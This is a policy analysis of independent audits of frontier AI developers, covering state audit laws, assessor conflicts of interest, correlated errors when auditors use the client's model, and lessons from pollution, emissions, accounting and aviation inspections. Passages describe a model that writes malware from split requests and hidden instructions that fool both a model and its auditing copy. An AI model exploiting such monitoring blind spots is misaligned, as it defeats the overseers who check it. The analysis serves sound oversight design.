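Of the laws already passed, only SB 315 clearly creates demand for audits. The Great American AI Act would create more. SB 813, AB 1405 and the Connecticut pilot organise the supply of assessors by determining who can call themselves approved or registered and how they must behave. SB 813 and the pilot might also create a little demand, because a company may want evidence to use in court, but neither guarantees that the evidence will win the case.

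The market for compulsory audits will probably be too small for the competitive industry that supporters of IVOs hope for. If six developers met the Illinois threshold, they would buy six audits a year in total, and the federal draft would raise that to twelve. Compulsory audits of more common products, such as chatbots for children, would create a much larger market.

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's rules for choosing IVOs are due, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. So the only state-approved auditors available for the first Illinois audits may be those in Connecticut's pilot. Illinois developers don't have to choose one of them, but doing so would be a simple way to show that they had taken competence seriously.

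### Do the state laws conflict?

Companies that sell the same model across the country may have to satisfy several states at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Companies commonly complain about such patchworks because each state can use its own definitions, deadlines and forms, and a company may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety.

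Supporters reply that the states are copying each other and that Congress has left them little choice. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers as largely harmonised, and says they have in effect created a national standard. The Daily Herald reported that, before signing SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

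The supporters have the better argument on audits for now. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires an audit, so the Illinois audit requirement doesn't conflict with them. The new rules on auditors are also compatible, since a firm that meets California's stricter rules on conflicts of interest could work in Illinois too. The most likely complication begins in 2029. The two states' frameworks overlap so much that Marlpit may want one report for both, and the auditor would then probably have to register in California. An auditor checking only Marlpit's compliance with Illinois law would not need California's permission.

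Developers will be more likely to face duplicate audits if other states copy Illinois. SB 315 lets a developer comply through a federal law if the state has recognised that law as equivalent and it requires independent audits at least as strict. It makes no such allowance for an audit under another state's law. California's SB 813 directs the agency to accept similar reports where practicable, and Connecticut asks its evaluators to recommend ways for states to recognise each other's verifiers. Illinois could add a similar provision before its first audits begin in 2028, so that developers don't pay for the same audit twice, without lowering the standard.

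## What makes an assessor independent?

Illinois bars a frontier developer's auditor from having a financial interest in the company, and California will also restrict some job moves. An assessor could obey both states' rules and still write a lenient report, because the developer picked the assessor, chose the questions, supplied the evidence and had a say in the published text.

Evaluators have started to write their own rules. The most detailed are in AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations of AI from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues borrow further rules from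 accounting and aviation.

The forum's members wrote AEF-1, the standard that they apply to themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares it to Swiss cheese and argues that it ignores what other fields, such as medicine, have learned about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's examples show ties between evaluators and developers, not altered findings, but several of the gaps in the standard are real.

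### Money

An assessor that gets most of its income from one developer risks losing that income if it annoys the developer. Brundage and colleagues say audit firms should not depend on any single client for a "material" share of revenue, meaning a share that could reasonably seem to threaten their independence. Other professions usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

Frontier AI has too few developers for that 10% threshold to work well. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17% of its income from each. To bring each client's share below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. Even that would probably rule out a specialist with two frontier clients, though a large accounting firm would meet the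 10% threshold.

Like AEF-1 and the Illinois act, they rule out fees that depend on the result. They also say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose any they own, because so many AI experts hold shares in frontier developers that a complete ban could leave too few auditors.

Money from a client's rival can also distort a report. It might make an assessor too harsh, which would mislead the public as badly as excessive leniency would. AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has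 any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still held.

When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule for AI could bar frontier developers from owning or controlling an assessor of any other frontier developer, and bar people with smaller ties to a rival of the developer being assessed from deciding the verdict.

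Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses all payment from developers could therefore still rely on a donor who owns part of an AI company. Publishing major donors' AI investments would at least let readers judge the evaluator's independence.

### Selection and dismissal

The developer usually controls the terms of an outside evaluation, whether or not it pays for the work (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI then chose its own assessors, and Anthropic set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture.

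If an assessor on a one-year contract embarrasses Marlpit, Marlpit can hire someone else the next year without dismissing the assessor, and nobody will know why. The best safeguard would be a rule that someone other than Marlpit appoints the assessor for several years, and that Marlpit can end the contract early only for misconduct or incompetence.

Existing proposals would require less. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot look for the assessor willing to accept the least access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants assessors to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Standard terms would help with access, but Marlpit could still choose the firm known to be the most lenient from several offering identical contracts.

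### People who change sides

On AEF-1's checklist, evaluators report whether any of their staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. They can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or is waiting for a job offer from it. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures, notes that METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR evidently did not hide the talks, but a less open organization could have given the same answer and said nothing more. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not show that recent employment.

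Scientific journals deal with this by considering past interests. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. A checklist for AI assessors could cover jobs and consulting over a similar period, as well as current job talks. Anyone discussing a job with the client should leave the assessment. California bans auditors from seeking a job with the client during an audit. Brundage and colleagues go further and want a waiting period for people moving between auditor and client in either direction.

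Some former jobs matter more than others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists links between the forum's members and the industry. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member organisation, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A job that someone left years ago is weak evidence of bias, especially if they kept no shares. Someone who hopes a company will hire them next month has a much stronger reason to go easy on it.

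### Reviewing one's own advice

California will ban auditors from auditing their own work, but embedded evaluators could do so unintentionally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously, suggest improvements and test whether fixes keep working. If an evaluator told Marlpit in March how to block split requests, then reported in June on whether the block worked, it would partly be judging its own idea.

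Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. In practice, the evaluator could describe a fault in detail and leave the repair to the developer. If the evaluator does suggest a repair, a colleague who had no part in the suggestion could test it.

Selling other services to a developer can also compromise an assessor's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. A large consultancy such as Accenture could fail to meet this condition if it earns much more from other work with a developer than from evaluating it.

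### Scope, evidence and publication

Even if a developer cannot influence an assessor's answers, it can limit the assessment by choosing the questions. OpenAI, for example, did not let METR investigate how training had produced its agents' behaviour. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk and protect AI companies more than the public. To prevent this, the assessor needs the right to add questions as problems emerge and to choose its own measurements, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. An assessor with that right could start with Marlpit's safeguards, investigate an unfamiliar name in an access log, and find all forty contractors.

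An assessor who asks the right questions still needs evidence to answer them. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an interface, without seeing the developer's live internal systems. Public bodies can also have limited access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint international exercise to test AI agents. Kenya got access to the model through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. Kenya had no commercial tie to the developer, but it may have been unable to repeat or continue the test alone. The paper recommends written access terms that last for several years, and direct access to models and computing power for every participant.

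Charnock and colleagues, like Amodei, want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk staff, and they would also require the developer to explain any refusal. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. They also want test setups that prevent the developer from watching, since a company that sees the questions can prepare its model for them. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried such a setup with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The setup keeps each side's secrets from the other, but so far the trials have involved only small systems that are not in commercial use.

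Finally, an assessor must be able to tell people what it found. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication already threaten the independence of the embedded assessments that developers promised in September. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, with limits on redaction similar to those in Amodei's plan, and would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would also let evaluators speak directly to the company's board and put a time limit on redaction, because a developer that can review a report indefinitely can prevent its publication.

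### When the assessor uses the client's model

Rules about money and careers do not cover assessors' use of AI. A large investigation can produce more records than people can read, so assessors now use AI to search them. If they use the client's own model, it may miss the same things it missed the first time.

Marlpit's model writes malware when a user splits the request into harmless-looking steps, because it does not recognise their combined purpose. If an assessor uses the same model to search Marlpit's logs for dangerous requests, the search will probably miss the ones that were split. Hidden instructions that trick Marlpit's model are also likely to trick the assessor's copy. Models tend to prefer text they would have written themselves, so the copy may accept the original's account too readily.

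*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that takes this into account. It is designed for audits of AI agents and audits by AI agents. It scores an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales, which the table gives in simplified form.

| Score | Who controls the assessor? | What does the assessor's AI share with the client's? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
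|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent under audit or the people who run it | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | At most the same cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record at the start |
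| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component; fixed-rule checks and a separate source of data support the findings | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware that produces the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but the audit gets 0 overall if that auditor uses the client's model to analyse the agent's own account of its actions. METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to analyse records that OpenAI supplied, so their work could get no more than 1.

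The mathematics shows how much a shared model can cost. Suppose that the client's model and the assessor's model each miss a fraction *p* of dangerous requests, and that *ρ* measures how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always). The fraction that both miss is then

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each miss 10% of the requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If the correlation between their mistakes, *ρ*, is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If *ρ* is 1, both miss the full 10%, and the second model catches nothing that the first misses.

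Running more copies of a model helps little. If the opinions of *n* models have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions. When *ρ* is 0.5, even a thousand models provide fewer than two. Using another company's model is better but does not fully solve the problem. In one experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine models from seven families judged the same texts and together provided only about two independent opinions. Software engineers found the same problem much earlier. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification, and the versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, apparently because some inputs are hard for everyone.

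This is why the highest score requires checks that involve no AI. A short program that compares Marlpit's access log with its list of a dozen approved employees will find the forty contractors every time, provided the log is genuine and complete. No such program can recognise every way of splitting up a request, so the assessor still needs people and unrelated models to look for split requests.

When a hidden instruction has fooled the client's agent, Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate that an outside firm using the client's family of models would catch and report it about 9% of the time, compared with 77% for a firm using unrelated models and fixed-rule checks. These estimates depend on assumptions, including that shared components cause 90% of the misses when both sides use the same model. Nobody has measured this in real audits, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its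 size.

The grading rule has weaknesses too. It treats a 2 on one scale as comparable to a 2 on another, although nobody has shown that they are. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that splitting one level of a scale in two could change an audit's grade even if the audit stayed the same. They also warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit amounts only to "well-attested irrelevance". Publishing all three scores would be more useful than publishing only the lowest, because readers could see which weakness lowered the grade.

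### When does honesty pay?

The earlier example of a verifier with five clients assumed that honesty was certain to cost it the client. A more general model drops that assumption. Suppose that an assessor has found Marlpit's faulty safeguards and cares only about money. It compares the expected cost of hiding the fault with the expected cost of reporting it, and reports the fault if

*pL* ≥ *qV*

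Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and *L* is what the assessor would then lose. *q* is the chance that honesty costs it the client, and *V* is the value of that client's future fees. (This *p* has nothing to do with the *p* for missed requests.)

Suppose *V* is $5 million and *q* is 0.4, so honesty has an expected cost of $2 million. If *L* is $20 million and *p* is 0.05, concealment has an expected cost of $1 million, so the assessor keeps quiet. The table changes *q* and then *p*, with everything else fixed.

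| Case | Expected cost of honesty (*qV*) | Expected cost of concealment (*pL*) | Does the assessor report the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | $1 million | No |
| *q* falls to 0.2 | $1 million | $1 million | Yes, just |
| *q* falls to 0.1 | $0.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| *p* rises to 0.10 | $2 million | $2 million | Yes, just |
| *p* rises to 0.20 | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |

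A long contract that Marlpit could not easily cancel would lower *q*, and government retests would raise *p*. If officials retested a random tenth of the assessor's work and always found the hidden fault, *p* would be at least 0.10, which is just enough in this example.

Raising the penalty is less reliable because an assessor cannot lose more than it has. A firm worth $3 million would go bankrupt well before it paid $20 million. With *L* at $3 million, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 67% for honesty to be more profitable. Large fines may therefore deter a global accounting firm but have little effect on a new specialist evaluator.

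*V* can also include more than fees. An evaluator that accepts no payment may still need the developer's permission to study its next model, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 cannot remove this pressure. The pressure is weaker for some evaluators. A commenter from Redwood Research, responding to the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, says that losing official relationships with developers would be a pity but would not threaten Redwood's existence. *V* is small for such an evaluator, so it loses little by being honest, even if the developer is certain to take offence.

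### Bias that nobody notices

The cover-up in the model is deliberate, but bias is often unconscious. Suppose the assessor tries 200 split requests and Marlpit's model produces working malware in three cases. The assessor has to decide whether this is a serious flaw or a rare accident. A Marlpit engineer, whom the assessor has come to like, explains that the company's monitoring would have caught all three users. The explanation is plausible, and the assessor, who would be glad to come back next year, accepts it without asking to see the monitoring data and reports that the risk is low.

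The assessor believes the report. It never weighs *p* against *q*, because it thinks it has nothing to conceal. A larger fine would not change its conclusion, although it might lead the assessor to write a longer justification. Retests are more useful because they can expose honest mistakes as well as lies.

Disclosure doesn't remove this kind of bias either. Readers learn that an assessor has a reason to be lenient, but they can't tell how much it affected the result. METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that the hope of future invitations had influenced their drafting, but they could only disclose the influence they had noticed.

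Leaving less room for judgement after the results are in helps more. The assessor could decide before testing that one working piece of malware in 200 attempts counts as a failure. A colleague who does not know which company made the model could judge the unclear cases. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too familiar with the people they assess. These measures are easier than finding a new way to pay for assessments, but they do not remove the assessor's motive to please the developer. That would require changing who pays the assessor or who decides whether to rehire it, which is why Brundage and colleagues called for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026.

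### What complete independence would cost

The people best able to find faults at a frontier developer have often worked at one. They know which logs the company keeps and which explanations sound wrong. *PNAS* uses a 48-month window for disclosure. If governments barred assessors who had worked at a frontier developer within that window, they would exclude nearly everyone who has worked at one since the release of ChatGPT. Requiring assessors to disclose that work instead would have almost no drawbacks.

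Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise for recent employees, who could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question while someone without such ties leads the audit. They acknowledge that the leader might become a figurehead who signs whatever the former employees write. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing. Like the heart specialists' rule, the compromise lets people with ties contribute what they know without giving them the final decision.

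Access is harder to reconcile with independence. An assessor that has no dealings with Marlpit can test only what Marlpit sells to the public, not inspect its access log. An embedded evaluator can see the log, but has to keep some of the company's secrets and get along with its staff. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. That risk is real, but an outside assessor would not have discovered the contractors. The AI Evaluator Forum suggests embedding several organisations at once and encouraging them to publish their disagreements. Marlpit would then have to persuade all of them to keep a fault quiet, although if it chose them all itself, it could still pick sympathetic ones.

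## What happened in other industries when companies paid their own inspectors?

AI assurance is too new for anyone to have measured how often assessors mislead the public to please a client. In other industries, companies have hired their own inspectors for decades, and economists have sometimes compared the inspectors' reports with the truth.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there have needed an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

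Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false readings. Illinois will require less of its AI auditors. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the results.

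Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator changed the system for about half of the 473 plants they studied in two industrial regions. For two years, the 233 plants in the reformed group followed different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
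- A central fund paid the auditor.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges took a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

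Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took new readings at some of the 240 plants that had stayed in the ordinary system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the plants, while the engineers found only 19% in that band. An auditor who makes up a number in that band avoids the cost of measuring and attracts little attention. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was obeying the law.

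Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing bad firms with good ones. This is a reason to worry more about the terms on which AI assessors work than about their reputations.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the drop at 28%. This estimate is less certain than the fall in false reports because a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group affect it heavily. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the high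 readings were genuine.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%. Honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that expected to be punished for a bad result. An AI developer that can safely ignore its assessor, like a plant just over the limit, has less reason to change.

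### Why nobody can credit one change

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central fund or the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues had only 473 plants, too few to test each change separately and get a clear answer.

They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee rises but nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Random assignment is little use if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. The whole package both reduced what auditors lost by reporting honestly and made it riskier for them to cover up violations.

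There is weaker evidence about which parts of the reform mattered. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. The ordinary group had no similar rise. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, apparently because they realised that their audits there could be re-checked too. Both findings suggest that checking the auditors matters in its own right, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

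Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. The official guidelines also require re-checks of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the trial's reforms cost around $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal every problem. For example, the engineers who do the re-checks could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

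### What competition does to an inspector

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages have to compete for customers on something else, and many drivers mainly want their car to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had the largest effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

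Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Bennett and colleagues had no re-checks, so they had to infer leniency from pass rates. Garages with many competitors nearby might have passed more cars because the cars they tested were cleaner, but two patterns are hard to explain unless some garages were cheating to keep customers. Competition did not raise pass rates at facilities run by organisations such as police departments and electricity companies, which test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. It also had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, for which the test leaves mechanics less room to tamper.

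They had good reason to, because drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars. New garages responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established ones did, presumably because they still had to build up a clientele. Most AI assessors now have to do the same.

These results count against Fathom's prediction that competing verifiers will "race to the top", because the garages were competing under government licences that the state enforced. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Each extra rival had only a small effect, though, and New York almost eliminated it by using a test that was harder to manipulate, which was a better remedy than restricting competition.

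### What makes a factory audit thorough

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. By comparing audits of the same factory, they estimated how much the result depended on who paid and who came:

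| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor has been to the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
| An auditor has a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |
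| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

The effect of payment in the factory audits is much smaller than the 80% improvement in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, and the arrangements also differed. The brand nearly always decided which factory suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid could not easily dismiss the auditor. Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. Even a brand that pays may not want to hear that its cheapest supplier is dangerous, so audits paid for by the brand are an imperfect benchmark for honesty.

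The result for returning auditors fits the worry about evaluators who become friends with an AI company's staff. The results for training and team composition show that thoroughness also depends on ordinary management decisions unrelated to conflicts of interest, such as whether a brand asks for a better-trained team, which it can do right away.

Nobody knows how many violations these factories had, because nobody re-checked the audits. Auditors have told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to share the more serious ones orally or by email and leave them out of the report. Factories also deceive honest auditors. *Hidden Harm* (2021), by the labour-rights group Transparentem, reports that workers at most of the sites the group had recently investigated described how employers or recruiters covered up possible abuses. Changing who pays the auditors would not stop this deception.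 Transparentem wants workers to play a larger part in audits, because they know what managers are hiding.

### Four failures and the missing safeguards

Statistics on small cheats cannot show how private checking fails when the stakes are very high. Four disasters give a better idea.

| Case | Who did the checking | Who employed or paid the checker | What the checker approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, an American energy company (bankrupt in 2001) | Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm | Enron | Accounts that concealed billions of dollars of debt |
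| US mortgage securities (collapsed in 2007 and 2008) | Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's | The banks that put the securities together | Top ratings for securities that lost much of their value |
| PIP breast implants (withdrawn in 2010) | TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier | PIP, the French manufacturer | The quality system of a factory that used unapproved industrial silicone |
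| Boeing 737 MAX (crashed in 2018 and 2019) | Boeing employees, on behalf of the US aviation regulator | Boeing | Much of the work on flight-control software that helped cause two crashes and 346 deaths |

#### Enron

Andersen had advised Enron on some of the arrangements it later audited. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), Andersen earned $5.7 million for advice on how to account for the partnerships at the centre of the scandal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) blames Enron's board for letting Andersen, the company's outside auditor, also do internal audits and consulting. The first missing safeguard was therefore a ban on auditors checking their own work, which California has now adopted for AI audits.

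Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so a limit on the share of income an auditor may earn from one client would not have helped. But Enron was the most important client of Andersen's Houston office and of the partner in charge of the audit, whose career depended on keeping the account. When an Andersen accounting expert repeatedly objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off the account. Any rule on the financial dependence of AI certifiers should cover the people who sign the report as well as the firm.

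The other missing safeguard was an outsider with the power to inspect audits. The big accounting firms reviewed one another, and in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. Congress soon created a separate regulator for auditors and restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked unsuccessfully for compulsory rotation of audit firms.

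The SEC and the federal energy regulator also failed to detect or stop the wrongdoing at Enron, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, so the case doesn't show that public inspectors would have caught it. Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of documents once trouble began, which made it harder to establish what had happened. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight of AI developers will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

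#### Credit ratings

A bank that wanted to sell a package of mortgages could show it to several rating agencies, get an early indication of the rating from each, and hire the one it preferred. The others earned little or nothing. An agency's income therefore depended on the rating it was likely to give, even though its fee formally did not, so a rule like the one in Illinois against fees tied to the result might not have prevented this practice.

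The agencies also made honest mistakes. They had little experience with these securities and assumed that house prices would not fall everywhere at once. But research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that ignorance was only part of the problem. At one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the staff who dealt with the banks, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that bond ratings rose when a third agency entered the market, much as pass rates did when another garage opened nearby.

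The same rating agencies, paid in the same way, had a much better record with ordinary company bonds. Thousands of companies issue these bonds, so no single company matters much to an agency, and decades of defaults show whether the ratings are accurate. By contrast, twelve banks arranged about 80% of the risky mortgage deals in a sample that the SEC examined in 2008, and the methods for rating those deals were new. This combination of a few powerful clients and untested methods worked badly, and certifiers of frontier AI would face it too.

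Demand from investors did not keep ratings accurate, because many investors mainly needed the rating to be high. Their own rules, or the government's, allowed them to buy only highly rated securities. A law that makes every AI developer buy an audit could similarly create customers who want the document and don't much care how well the audit was done. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge banks for their initial work whether or not they won the contract. That change was needed several years earlier, along with a public record of how each agency's ratings had turned out.

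#### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with silicone intended for industrial use. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body under EU law, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant during those years. PIP's founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence before inspections. French inspectors found the evidence in 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

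Paying TÜV from a central fund might have made it more suspicious, but an honest, well-paid inspector who read the same documents on the same announced visits could still have missed the fraud. The inspections lacked evidence that PIP did not control. Someone could have cut open an implant bought from a hospital, or compared how much approved silicone PIP bought with how many implants it sold. The EU now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. Surprise visits had no clear effect in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, so the samples and purchase records probably matter more than surprise.

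Inspectors' legal duties were also weak. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but had to act once it had evidence of a problem. Inspectors are less likely to find such evidence if they skip these checks. A law on AI audits could avoid this by listing what the assessor must examine even if nothing seems wrong.

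#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, around 1,500 employees belonged to the unit that did this, and fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

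The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's involvement. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but several FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not learn of it, and the FAA delegated most of its work on MCAS to Boeing. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

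The FAA and its predecessors had delegated checks to industry employees for decades, while flying became very safe. Delegation failed at Boeing because the FAA depended on the company to tell it which parts needed the agency's own attention. The FAA lacked the knowledge and staff to take back a task when it became more dangerous. The employees who did the checking also lacked protection, since they relied on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who does this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with it.

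The case is a warning for AI about dividing the work between government testers and private assessors according to risk. A developer can add a dangerous ability to a model after the government has classed the model as routine. The government then needs to learn of the change, and the developer may be slow to report it.

### Private checking that worked

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests electrical goods and many other products. Chicago insurers helped an electrician, William Henry Merrill, set it up in 1894, when badly designed wiring was causing fires that they had to pay for. Manufacturers later began paying for the tests and still do, and UL's mark is still widely trusted. No trial has shown how many fires UL prevented, and its effect is hard to separate from improvements in building codes and firefighting over the same period. But UL has gone more than a century without a scandal on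 the scale of Enron, even though it is paid by the companies whose products it tests.

Several conditions helped:

- Insurers lost money when a dangerous product passed, so UL's founders and early backers wanted strict tests.
- UL had thousands of clients, and could afford to lose any one of them.
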